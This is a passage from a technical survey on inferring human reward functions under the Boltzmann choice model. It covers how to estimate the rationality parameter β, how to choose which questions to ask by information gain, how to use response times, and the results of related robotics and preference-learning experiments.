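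The researchers ran 945 such pairs with different priors, temperatures and levels of altruism. By the last round, the correlation between the observers' estimates and the choosers' true altruism was 0.886. It depended strongly on temperature, which is 1/β. Over the last three rounds, the correlation was between 0.93 and 0.95 for the third of choosers with the lowest temperatures and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the third with the highest. (One subheading in the paper has beliefs updating faster at high temperature, but the text and results beneath it show the reverse.)

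The prior mattered too. With the noisiest choosers, observers who began with a narrow prior reached 0.80, and those who began with a wide one reached 0.84. A wide prior also sped up learning, and its effect on speed was clearer than that of a low temperature.

The results are encouraging, since 24 very noisy choices were enough to rank the choosers roughly correctly. But a correlation only measures whether the estimates are in the right order, so the correlations could have been just as high if every observer had been ten times too confident.

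### Why more answers do not cure overconfidence

If the commuter's record now covers 40 mornings, 30 on the coast road and 10 on the motorway, the coast road leads by 20 and the odds that the commuter is relaxed are exp(20β). At β = 3 they are exp(60), or about 10²⁶ to 1. But at β = 3 a relaxed commuter should err by taking the motorway on 5% of mornings, and this one took it on 25%. The chance of ten or more such errors in 40 mornings would be about 1 in 76,000.

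Bayes' rule does not reveal this problem, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. With β = 3, a relaxed commuter would be very unlikely to produce this record, and a hurried one would be far less likely still. The rescaling step then removes the improbability they share. The analyst needs a separate check to notice the problem, such as comparing the predicted error rate with the observed one.

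A β of about 1.1 would match the 25% error rate, and the odds would then be 3.5 billion to 1. Setting β too high is harmless here, since the user is almost certainly relaxed either way. It does harm when a program uses the calculated probability to decide when to stop asking questions. If the program stops at 99%, a lead of two answers is enough at β = 3. But if the user really picks the better route 75% of the time, the first lead of two will point the wrong way one time in ten, while the calculated risk is 1 in 400. With β = 1.1, the program would wait for a lead of five and be wrong about one time in 250.

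Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error, because the log-odds are always β times the lead. A program that assumes β = 3 when the right value is 1.1 will always report log-odds 2.7 times too large.

More data can even make matters worse if all the hypotheses are wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two false hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, the two are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The gap between the number of heads and tails tends to grow with more tosses, so after 100 tosses there is a 37% chance that the odds favour one of the hypotheses by at least a million to one. The same would happen to an analyst who considered only relaxed and hurried commuters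 but observed one who was indifferent between the two roads.

These examples are harsh in one respect, because they restrict the gap to +1 or −1. If the weights could take any size, they would compensate for the wrong β, and at β = 3 the gap would settle near 0.37. Overconfidence is therefore most serious when the size of the weights is constrained, for example by a short list of hypotheses or a tight prior.

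*The Missing Coefficients* proves that, under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the single Boltzmann model whose predictions come closest to people's real choice probabilities, even if people don't follow a Boltzmann model. A very narrow posterior therefore shows only that the user gave many answers, and the weights at its centre may still be wrong.

### Acting on the mean or on the whole posterior

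If a program has to act now and only average reward matters, it can use the posterior mean of the weights without losing any average reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for plans of any length. A plan's reward is linear in the weights, so its average over the posterior equals its reward at the average weights. For the commuter after four mornings at β = 1, the average weight on ten minutes is 0.88 × (−1) + 0.12 × (−3) = −1.24. The coast road leads by 0.76 on these weights, so it is the right choice on average.

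The mean can also be a better guide than the single most probable reward function. Brown and colleagues trained game-playing programs on both. In the racing game Enduro, the program trained on the mean scored 488 and the other scored 135. Training on the mean also gave higher scores in two other games and slightly lower scores in the remaining two.

But the mean leaves out the spread, which determines whether another question is worth asking. If the program recommends the coast road and the user is hurried, the user loses 1 unit of reward. The expected loss is therefore the probability that the user is hurried, which is also the most that a question settling the matter could be worth. After the four mornings, this probability is 0.27 at β = 0.5, 0.12 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 3. If answering such a question lowers the user's reward by 0.05, the program should ask in the first two cases and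 act without asking in the third.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works this way. It keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean, considers the possible answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement in its next action outweighs the burden of asking. In a household planning task with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about 6 points better than one that always asked. The systems compared are quite different, so these results don't isolate the benefit of keeping the whole posterior.

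The spread also helps identify risky plans. In the shooting game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that did nothing until the emulator timed out after nearly 100,000 steps. Its predicted score, averaged over the posterior, was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. In the real game, doing nothing scored 0 and the trained policy scored 2,587. Doing nothing probably had the higher predicted score because the inferred reward included a small bonus for every step survived. The 5th percentile of the predicted scores ranked the two policies correctly, at −1,557 for doing nothing and 31.5 for the trained policy.

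Choosing cautiously, based on the spread of predicted returns, can also reject the best plan. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward function had an actual game score of 401, far above the others, but the 5th percentile of its predicted return was −370. A policy that never released the ball scored 0, with a 5th percentile of 1. The recorded games had never scored above 32, so they contained little evidence about play this good. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each of these two policies, ranking the better policy's game above the original recordings and the other's below them, and repeated the inference. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the better policy and fell to −13.5 for the one that never released the ball.

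## Which questions, and what level of expertise, reveal the most

Which question an analyst should ask next, and whom to ask if several people are available, depends on what the analyst still needs to learn. A comparison can reveal which option someone values more, and also how much more.

To learn only which option is better, the analyst should ask the person with the highest β. Suppose the reward gap is equally likely to be +d or −d, as it was for the relaxed and hurried commuters. An answer from someone who never errs settles the matter, so it carries one bit of information. For anyone else it carries 1 − H(p) bits, where p = σ(βd) and

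H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of the answer, a measure of unpredictability that peaks at 1 bit for a coin toss. One answer is worth about 0.04 bits at βd = 0.5, 0.59 at 2.4 and nearly 1 at 10.

The size of the gap is a different matter, because a person who never errs reveals only the order. For a single gap and a known β, one answer adds β²p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimate. To find the best β, write u for βd and multiply by d², which is constant. The quantity to maximise is then u²p(1 − p), in which the first factor grows with u and the second shrinks. Its slope is

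u p(1 − p) × [2 − u(2p − 1)]

which is zero when u(2p − 1) = 2. The solution is u ≈ 2.4, where p ≈ 0.917. The most informative person therefore errs about 8% of the time.

| βd | Error rate | Bits about which option is better | Answers needed to measure the gap to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.04 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 8% | 0.59 | 228 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.94 | 602 |
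| 10 | 0.005% | 0.999 | 22,000 |

The last column uses the large-sample formula, and "within 10%" means a standard error of a tenth of the gap. Reaching that precision takes about 97 times as many answers at βd = 10 as at βd = 2.4. At βd = 10, a person makes about one mistake in 22,000 answers, so the estimate depends on very few mistakes. The 228 answers needed at βd = 2.4 contain about 19 mistakes.

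### The same number in transport surveys

Transport economists also arrived at 2.4. They can't choose how reliable travellers are, so they choose how far apart to set the options in a survey. Clark and Toner (1997), in *Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology*, recommend questions with a scaled gap of 2.399, at which people choose one option about 92% of the time.

This went against the usual advice to ask hard questions, where the answer is close to 50/50. That advice is right when the feature differences have a fixed size, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. But if a designer can make the differences larger, doing so reveals more, up to a gap of 2.4, even though the answers become more predictable.

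If only the ratio of two weights matters, such as the price a traveller puts on a minute, the theory sets no limit on how much the options can differ. Precision improves when both features differ greatly but the differences nearly cancel out. One of Clark and Toner's designs includes a choice between saving 12 hours and saving £14.66. In theory, this design makes the estimated value of time more than twenty times as precise. Clark and Toner treat such large differences as a drawback, but a version with differences of around £1 and 50 minutes kept only a small part of the gain.

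In *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues tested the method on real people in 1996. Staff at the University of Leeds chose between nine pairs of parking options that differed in permit cost, time spent looking for a space and walking time. In theory, the new questions should have raised the ratio of each weight to its standard error by 48–106% over a conventional design, but the actual gains were 4–47%. The fitted weights were only about a third as large as those from the conventional questions, as if β had fallen by two thirds. Toner and colleagues suspect that the unrounded numbers were awkward, or that some options were so extreme that people didn't take them seriously. Either way, β depended on the questions as well as on the people, and the calculation behind the 2.4 result doesn't account for this.

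Researchers can still learn from someone who never errs if the questions vary. Toner and colleagues describe nine questions, each offering a time saving at a price between 0.75 and 4 pence a minute. A perfectly consistent traveller accepts every price below their own value of time and refuses every price above it. If they accept 1.50 pence and refuse 1.67, their value lies in between. A traveller who accepts all nine prices reveals only that their value is above 4 pence. Errorless choices can therefore reveal the ratios between weights, but not the size of the weights.

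### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett and colleagues turned the trade-off between order and size into a rule for choosing which teacher to ask. The teachers are people who share the same reward weights but differ in β, and the program is given each teacher's β. The program draws two options at random. For each teacher, it computes the posterior that would result from each possible answer, and the error of that posterior under every candidate set of weights. It averages these errors, weighting each case by its current probability, and asks the teacher with the lowest expected error. Barnett and colleagues measured error in two ways. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the true weights and weights drawn from the posterior. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true weights.

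They first looked at normally distributed beliefs about a single weight. When the distribution was centred on zero, so that each option was equally likely to be the better one, a larger β was better. A wider distribution also favoured a larger β. When the distribution was narrow and off-centre, one option was already very likely to be the better one, and for some such beliefs the best β was only about 1.

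The commuter example shows why. The highest available β is best for finding out whether the gap between the coast road and the motorway is +1 or −1. But if the analyst already knows that the commuter prefers the coast road, and wants to find out whether the gap is 1 or 2, a lower β can be better. At β = 10, the commuter takes the coast road practically every morning whichever gap is correct, so one trip provides only about 0.00002 bits of information. One trip provides 0.018 bits at β = 3 and 0.026 at β = 1, with a peak of 0.034 at about β = 1.6. This value of β is 2.4 divided by the average of the two gaps, 1.5.

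Barnett and colleagues then tested the rule on their simulated restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had a score from 1 to 10 for cleanliness, another for spiciness, and a yes or no for vegan food. There were 21 teachers, with values of β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The researchers did 100 runs of 100 questions each, with new true weights for every run. They compared their rule with always asking the most reliable teacher, always asking the teacher with β = 1, and picking a teacher at random. Every method used the same pairs of restaurants, so the methods differed only in which teacher answered.

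The rule beat all three alternatives on both measures of error. The best β started high and fell as the answers came in. Early on, the better restaurant in a pair was still unknown, and reliable teachers could settle that quickly. Later, the better one was usually clear, but the program still had to estimate the size of the gap between the two, which it could do only from teachers' mistakes.

The rule moved from teachers who almost never err to teachers who err slightly more often, which does not show that careless people make better teachers. The gaps between random restaurants in the simulation were large, with a standard deviation of about 30, so even the teacher with β = 1 would err on only a few per cent of questions.

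The benefit also depends on knowing β. An occasional mistake is evidence of a small gap only if the analyst knows how often the person errs on gaps of a given size. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have this information, and that people may differ in their tastes or be reliable only on some subjects.

### Choosing what to ask

Programs that choose their own questions became common in robotics after *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Its program designed pairs of driving manoeuvres and asked people which they preferred, choosing each question by a rule called volume removal. Before Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one, an answer reduces the probability of every candidate set of reward weights, some more than others. The program picks the question that is expected to remove the most probability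 in total. In simulated driving, this method learned faster than methods that didn't choose or design their questions.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in volume removal. The expected volume removed is 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the probability of the first answer, averaged over the program's beliefs. This is largest when p̄ is one half, whatever the reason. If a question offers the same option twice, every candidate predicts a 50/50 answer, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues remark that volume removal works in practice only because search algorithms tend to get stuck on some other question before they find this one.

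Their alternative was information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. For any question, it equals

H(p̄) − average of H(p) over the candidate weights

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, because the person might still choose either option. The difference is how much the answer would reveal about the weights, on average. The next table compares both rules on four questions, assuming β = 1 and that the commuter is equally likely to be relaxed or hurried.

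| Question | Relaxed user picks the first option | Hurried user picks the first option | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coast road or the coast road again | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| The coast road or the motorway | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| The same trade-off, twice as large | 88% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |
| A route ten minutes faster or an equally comfortable slow one | 73% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.07 bits |

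Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score. Information gain favours the third, which is hard for the program to predict but fairly easy for either kind of commuter to answer. The fourth is also easy, but both kinds of commuter would probably give the same answer.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, with every speed up to 10 metres per second equally likely at the start. If the robot chooses its questions by volume removal, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect chooser's answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but a real person can't tell the two apart.

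In four simulated tasks, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on early questions. Fifteen people answered questions about two of the simulations, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order and rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulations where the researchers compared final results, people also preferred the behaviour the robot learned through information gain.

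The same rule can determine when to stop. If the burden of answering each question is measured in bits, the program keeps asking as long as some question's information gain exceeds its burden. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal even though each decision is based on only the next question, because a question never becomes more informative, on average, after other questions are answered. Setting the burden is hard because someone must decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

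### How the wrong β picks the wrong questions

Information gain depends on β, so a program with the wrong β will misjudge how hard its questions are. Suppose a program assumes β = 10 and can ask about a gap of either ±0.5 or ±2. It gives the two questions almost equal values, 0.94 and 1 bit. If the user's real β is 1, they are worth 0.04 and 0.47 bits. The program could therefore choose the first question because it takes slightly less time or effort, even though it is less than a tenth as useful. As the assumed β rises, the second term of the formula approaches zero for any options that are not exactly tied. Information gain then ranks questions in the same way as volume removal, and the robot again asks about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

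Assuming too low a β causes the opposite problem, making the program too likely to ask questions with obvious answers. At β = 0.1, the program treats all answers as nearly random and rates the second and fourth questions in the table almost equally, at about 0.0018 bits each. But if the user's β is 3, the choice between the coast road and the motorway gives 0.72 bits, while the choice between a fast route and an equally comfortable slow one gives only 0.02, because nearly everyone takes the fast route.

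When the goal is to measure the size of a gap, overestimating β loses less precision than underestimating it by the same factor. Suppose an analyst designs a question to have βd = 2.4. If the assumed β is three times too high, the real βd is 0.8 and the answer provides 31% of the best possible precision. If the assumed β is three times too low, the real βd is 7.2 and the answer provides 9%. Toner and colleagues likewise advise designers who are unsure to assume weights somewhat larger than they expect to find, which has the same effect as assuming a higher β. The advice for updating is the reverse, because too high a β makes the posterior overconfident. An analyst can use one value of β to choose questions and a lower one to interpret the answers.

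In their calculations, the parking design was fairly robust to errors of this kind. It improved the ratio of each weight to its standard error by 48–106% over the conventional design when the true weights were half as large as the designers had assumed, and by 19–83% when they were twice as large.

Other errors in the model can also lead to poor choices of questions. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) describes tests in which a program fitted a curve of the wrong form to data. When the program chose data points mainly for informativeness, and gave little weight to covering the typical range, it did worse than with random points. These tests involved numerical measurements, not preferences, but the same could happen with comparisons, because a question that is highly informative under the wrong model may be one on which the model is especially wrong. Bıyık and colleagues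 accept that the accuracy of the assumed choice model limits their method.

### Questions for training language models

Developers of language models usually choose questions from a large pool of existing response pairs. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One simple method picks the pairs whose predicted choice is closest to 50/50, and another picks those with the largest predicted reward gap. Two versions of D-optimality gave the best and most stable results. D-optimality is a classical method that picks a batch of questions to make the range of plausible weights as small as possible across all directions combined. It favours pairs with very different features but moderate reward gaps. The version that accounts for earlier answers is equivalent to information gain when the posterior is normal.

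The researchers also found that comparing responses to different prompts helps. This gives the program more pairs to choose from, but annotators must then judge, for example, whether a poem is better as a poem than a recipe is as a recipe.

D-optimality is designed for learning the weights, but sometimes only the order of the responses matters. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) considers a program that must predict the preferred response in every pair. Suppose that, with high confidence, the reward gap is between 1 and 5 in one pair and between −0.2 and 0.3 in another. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would work on the first gap, because its range is wider. Zhao and Jun's method would work on the second, because the better response in the first pair is already clear. The method divides the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap,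 and chooses questions to reduce the largest of these ratios. On real preference datasets and synthetic data, it needed fewer answers than existing methods.

Near-ties are not always the most informative questions. If two responses differ slightly in length and politeness, asking about a pair that differs more in the same features can measure the same combination of weights with fewer mistakes.

A program that only needs to find the best option can also ignore most of the ranking. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) tests a rule that picks the comparison expected to improve the final recommendation the most. The simulated users made errors on either 10% or 30% of comparisons among the top 1% of options. At both error rates, the rule beat nearly all its competitors over the first 100 questions.

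### Asking about what the person neglected

All these methods start from a prior, and a misleading prior wastes questions. In robotics the prior often comes from demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines demonstrations with comparison questions chosen by information gain. But someone guiding a robot arm with a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep the arm away from people. A learner that assumes one β for everything will infer that the person doesn't mind the arm coming close to people. It may then spend its first questions correcting this error.

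Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, propose a remedy in which the robot sorts features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It detects neglect from the variation in the demonstrations and asks a language model which features are irrelevant. It then keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, forgets what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so when the robot chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about them.

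The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. To model the effect, Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β on each question, so the log-odds are the sum over features of β × weight × feature difference. A β of zero means the person ignored that feature. Because β and the weight are multiplied, a neglected feature has the same effect on behaviour as an unimportant one, which is why the demonstrations misled the robot.

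The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying objects past a stove or a laptop. They compared editing the robot's beliefs with the standard method, which also chose questions by information gain. Averaged over 20 versions of the task, the movements chosen with edited beliefs scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. Correcting only the irrelevant features worked better than the standard method but worse than the full method, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading inferences about neglected features.

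The benefit of telling people what to focus on was less clear. With one neglected feature, performance rose quickly and then declined. The answers revealed more and more about that feature but nothing about how it should trade off against the others. When the same instruction was added to the standard method without editing its beliefs, performance levelled off below that of the standard method alone.

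In a study with 12 people, the edited beliefs and the instruction each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and they worked better together. People found the questions easier with the instruction but showed no significant preference for having it. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study doesn't test the whole system. In the simulations, the robot sometimes misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded correct information about it. This made the learned reward worse at first, until the answers replaced the lost information.

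### Decisions under uncertainty

A perfectly reliable person can also reveal how much they care about something when they must act without all the facts. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell consider an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a heart attack incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c from treating and q(1 − c) from not treating. The doctor should therefore treat whenever q is at least c.

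If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, whatever their values of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method could then recover c from any number of decisions. When the diagnosis is uncertain, doctors with different values of c can decide differently. A doctor who treats at a 12% risk but not at 8% has a c between 0.08 and 0.12, which means they consider a missed heart attack roughly ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

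The number of decisions needed to find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

ln(2/δ) / (ε × density of cases near c)

If the patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, finding c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740. No method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

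This uncertainty differs from the noise in the Boltzmann model, because the doctor makes no random mistakes and β is in effect infinite. The varying risks take the place of the errors in comparisons. Each patient presents a different gamble, and the point where the doctor switches reveals the relative costs. The traveller who accepted 1.50 pence a minute and refused 1.67 revealed a ratio in the same way.

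The method tolerates some systematic flaws. If the analyst knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them, the same formula holds with the risk calculated from those two measurements. If the analyst doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, recovering c takes further assumptions and more decisions, and the number of decisions needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

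Laidlaw and Russell assume that the analyst knows the true risks and that the doctor minimises expected cost, but either assumption may not hold. If a doctor with c = 0.2 believes every risk is double its true value, they will start treating at a true risk of 10%, and the analyst will conclude that c is 0.1.

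## Estimating the expertise parameter and the cost of getting it wrong

The simplest way to choose β is to leave it at 1. Ghosal and colleagues note that most researchers have done this or picked another fixed value by rule of thumb, and have used that value for every kind of feedback. This is harmless for a single user as long as the reward weights can grow or shrink to compensate. But if something else fixes the size of the reward, such as a partly hand-written reward function, choosing β amounts to guessing the user's error rate. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an alternative that assumes the same chance of a mistake on every question, but the analyst still has to choose or estimate that chance.

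### Calibration questions

Suppose a user answers 40 calibration questions, whose correct answers the analyst already knows. Each has a reward gap of 1, and the user gets 30 right. The Boltzmann model predicts that a share σ(β) of the answers will be correct, so the best estimate is the β that makes this share 75%:

β = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

The standard error is 1/√(40 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.37, so the answers are compatible with any β from about 0.4 to 1.8. If the commuter from the earlier examples favours the coast road by five trips, the probability that they are relaxed is 88% at β = 0.4 and 99.99% at β = 1.8. Averaging the posterior over the plausible values of β is safer than plugging in 1.10 as if it were exact.

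Larger gaps make better calibration questions, up to a point. Because β and d enter the model only through their product, the best value of βd is again 2.4. With gaps of 2.2 instead of 1, the same 40 questions would reduce this user's standard error to 0.26. The analyst doesn't know β beforehand, so a mixture of gaps is sensible. The best estimate is then the β at which the model's expected total reward equals the total the user earned. Even with ideal gaps, measuring β to within 10% takes 228 answers, the same number as measuring a gap to that precision.

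The harder problem is finding a reward that the analyst knows and the user will act on. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a scoring rule and asked them to follow it. They acknowledge that this assumes an experimenter can "incept" a reward function in someone, although they cite a driving-simulator study in which a similar calibration worked well. The method also assumes that people are as careful when acting on their own values as when following a scoring rule they are given.

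A calibrated value of β may not hold from one question to the next. In the model of *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a person who doesn't process the relevant information has β = 0 on that question, so their answer carries no information about the reward gap, however well they did on the calibration. Merker and colleagues use a separate value for each feature, but this doesn't help because their robot assumes these values before it asks. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents software for collecting several kinds of feedback, suggests measuring β across different tasks and groups of users and using the results as priors in later studies, which would at least give those studies a range instead of a guess.

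### Asking the same question twice

When nobody knows the right answers, an analyst can repeat questions and count how often the user gives the same answer. If the user picks the better option with probability p each time, and the two answers are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 62.5% therefore implies that p is 75% and βd is about 1.10. Repeating a question doesn't separate β from the gap d, so repetition is more useful as a check on a fitted model. If the model gives one answer a 95% probability, but the user's own answers to that question match only 62.5% of the time, the model is too confident.

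Pooling questions of different difficulty makes people look more reliable than they are. Suppose half the questions are toss-ups and the other half are so obvious that the user never errs. The average agreement is 75%, which the formula converts to a reliability of 85%, but the user picks the better option only 75% of the time.

Memory has a similar effect. If the user with 75% reliability remembers one answer in five and repeats it, agreement rises from 62.5% to 70%. The formula then gives a reliability of 82% and a βd of 1.5, which is more than a third too high. Someone who misreads a question the same way both times will also agree with themselves perfectly. Putting weeks between the repetitions reduces the effect of memory but not that of a consistent misunderstanding.

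### Inferring expertise and reward together

A Bayesian analyst can also treat β as unknown. Suppose the analyst starts with equal probabilities for β = 0.5, 1 and 3, and equal probabilities for the relaxed and hurried weights. After the commuter chooses the coast road on 30 mornings and the motorway on 10, the probability is 81% for β = 1, 19% for β = 0.5 and about 1 in 15,000 for β = 3. Updating by Bayes' rule has nearly ruled out β = 3, whereas the analyst who had fixed β at 3 needed a separate check to notice that the commuter erred too often for that value.

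This works because both sets of weights imply a gap of size 1. If the gap could be any size, the prior would determine how βd is split between β and d.

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, applied joint inference to imperfect behaviour. In their simulations, a person steers a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The robot infers how much the person cares about each rule and how skilled they are at steering. It considers 5 to 20 sets of weights and six levels of expertise. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale. (The paper uses β for the temperature, so its high values belong to novices. The levels below are in terms of expertise.)

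After about five demonstrations, the robot could usually tell whether the person's expertise was low, medium or high. It needed about 15 to learn the weights, although the weights it inferred after 10 already led to nearly the right behaviour. For the least skilled people, it couldn't distinguish an expertise of 0.1 from 0.2 after 20 demonstrations, but its estimates improved with 40.

When the robot instead assumed a fixed, wrong level of expertise, its regret, a measure of how much the inferred weights worsen behaviour, was about a hundred times larger. This was a severe test, since the assumed value always came from the wrong group and was off by a factor of at least five. Conversely, when the robot assumed the wrong weights and inferred only expertise, it often misjudged how skilled people were, because a skilled person pursuing an unexpected goal can look like a clumsy one pursuing the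 expected goal.

The list of hypotheses matters too. When the person's true weights and expertise were not on it, the average error in expertise tripled and regret was about six times larger. For these people, the fixed list produced about 2.5 times as much regret as a slower method that searched a continuous range of values.

### Response times

Response times also provide evidence about β without requiring a known reward. A careful user with mild preferences may make the same choices as a careless user with strong preferences, but should take longer.

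*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) makes this precise with a model from psychology called the EZ diffusion model. While someone compares two options, noisy evidence builds up and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap d. The person decides when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a or −a, so a measures their caution. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then

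P(A over B) = σ(2ad)

average choice / average decision time = d / a

The first equation is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a. Choices alone determine the product of a and d. Choices and decision times together also determine their ratio, and therefore both values. Suppose two users take the coast road 75% of the time, one with a gap of 1 and β = 1.1, and the other with a gap of 0.5 and β = 2.2. According to the model, the second user takes four times as long to decide.

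The separation depends on assuming, by convention, that everyone turns reward into evidence at the same speed and with the same noise. A user whose evidence builds up half as fast for the same reward gap would produce the same choices and response times as one who cares half as much. Using response times therefore replaces an assumption about how careful users are with one about how fast they think.

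Researchers have mostly used response times to measure reward gaps, not expertise. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that the error in estimating rewards grows exponentially with the size of the reward when the learner uses only choices, but much more slowly when it also uses response times. Times help because a larger gap makes people choose faster, even when they always pick the same option. By their formula, if the barrier is known, measuring a gap to within 10% at βd = 10 takes about 20 timed answers, compared with 22,000 untimed ones. At βd = 1 the difference is small, with 433 timed answers needed compared with 509 untimed ones.

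But Sawarni and colleagues fix the barrier, a, at 1 in their main analysis, and otherwise learn the reward divided by a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* also estimates the weights divided by a, which is enough to find the best option. It tested a formula that recovers the gap itself, and therefore a, but the formula performed well less consistently in simulations based on three real datasets.

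Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, adapt to new people without retraining. They too keep the barrier fixed. They prove that, from choices alone, a one-layer version of the network can't predict every new person correctly, even with unlimited data. The limit comes from the network rather than the choices, since ordinary logistic regression recovers βw from enough varied choices.

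Real response times also reflect reading time, interruptions and differences in speed between people. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator, and uses only their order. With simulated times, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Ignoring the absolute times makes the method more robust, but an analyst would need them to compare one annotator's caution with another's.

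### Fitted and default values in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether measuring β is worth the effort. Their simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, where each of four colours was worth a different number of points. A learner inferred these values from demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, or emergency stops, in which the person chose when to halt a robot on its planned path. The learner considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, with weight vectors all scaled to the same length so that larger weights could not be mistaken for a larger β.

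For each type of feedback, the learner first estimated β from five answers about each of four random calibration rewards. It then received five answers about an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with one that assumed β = 1 and one that knew the true β. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means acting as well as if the true reward were known and 1 means doing no better than moving at random.

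When people were very noisy, fitting β gave much lower regret than assuming β = 1, and nearly as low as using the true value. The average error in the fitted β was 0.05 to 0.06. An error that small is very unlikely for comparisons by people with β near 1 or above, since even 20 ideal comparisons would leave a standard error of about a third of β. The benefit of fitting β doesn't depend on such precision, because even a rough estimate can show that someone is far noisier than the default assumes.

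The simulated people in the next experiments had systematic biases. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, people with extremal bias paid too much attention to the most intense moment, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. All of them chose with β = 1 according to their biased values, so the default matched their noise. With demonstrations, fitting β still reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, because a lower β accounted for part of the bias as extra noise. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

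Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic. The best β for an optimist varied from one reward function to another, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards didn't transfer well. At some strengths of optimism, no combination of reward function and β came close to matching the person's behaviour. With extreme myopia, β was stable and the Boltzmann model fit the behaviour closely, but many different rewards fit about equally well, so the learner couldn't tell which one was true.

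Expertise also affected which feedback was most useful. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, even though people were equally reliable at both types of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among many paths, and a noisy person will often take one that reveals little. A well-chosen comparison has only two options, and choosing either is informative.

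Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The learner estimated β from four of the functions and used that estimate to infer the fifth. Demonstrations were difficult by design, because the grid advanced six steps a second and the marker kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

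Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and especially when the learner chose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not fully independent. Because the experimenters supplied every reward function, the study shows that β can transfer from one assigned reward function to another, but not that it transfers to people's own preferences.

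### Guessing too high and guessing too low

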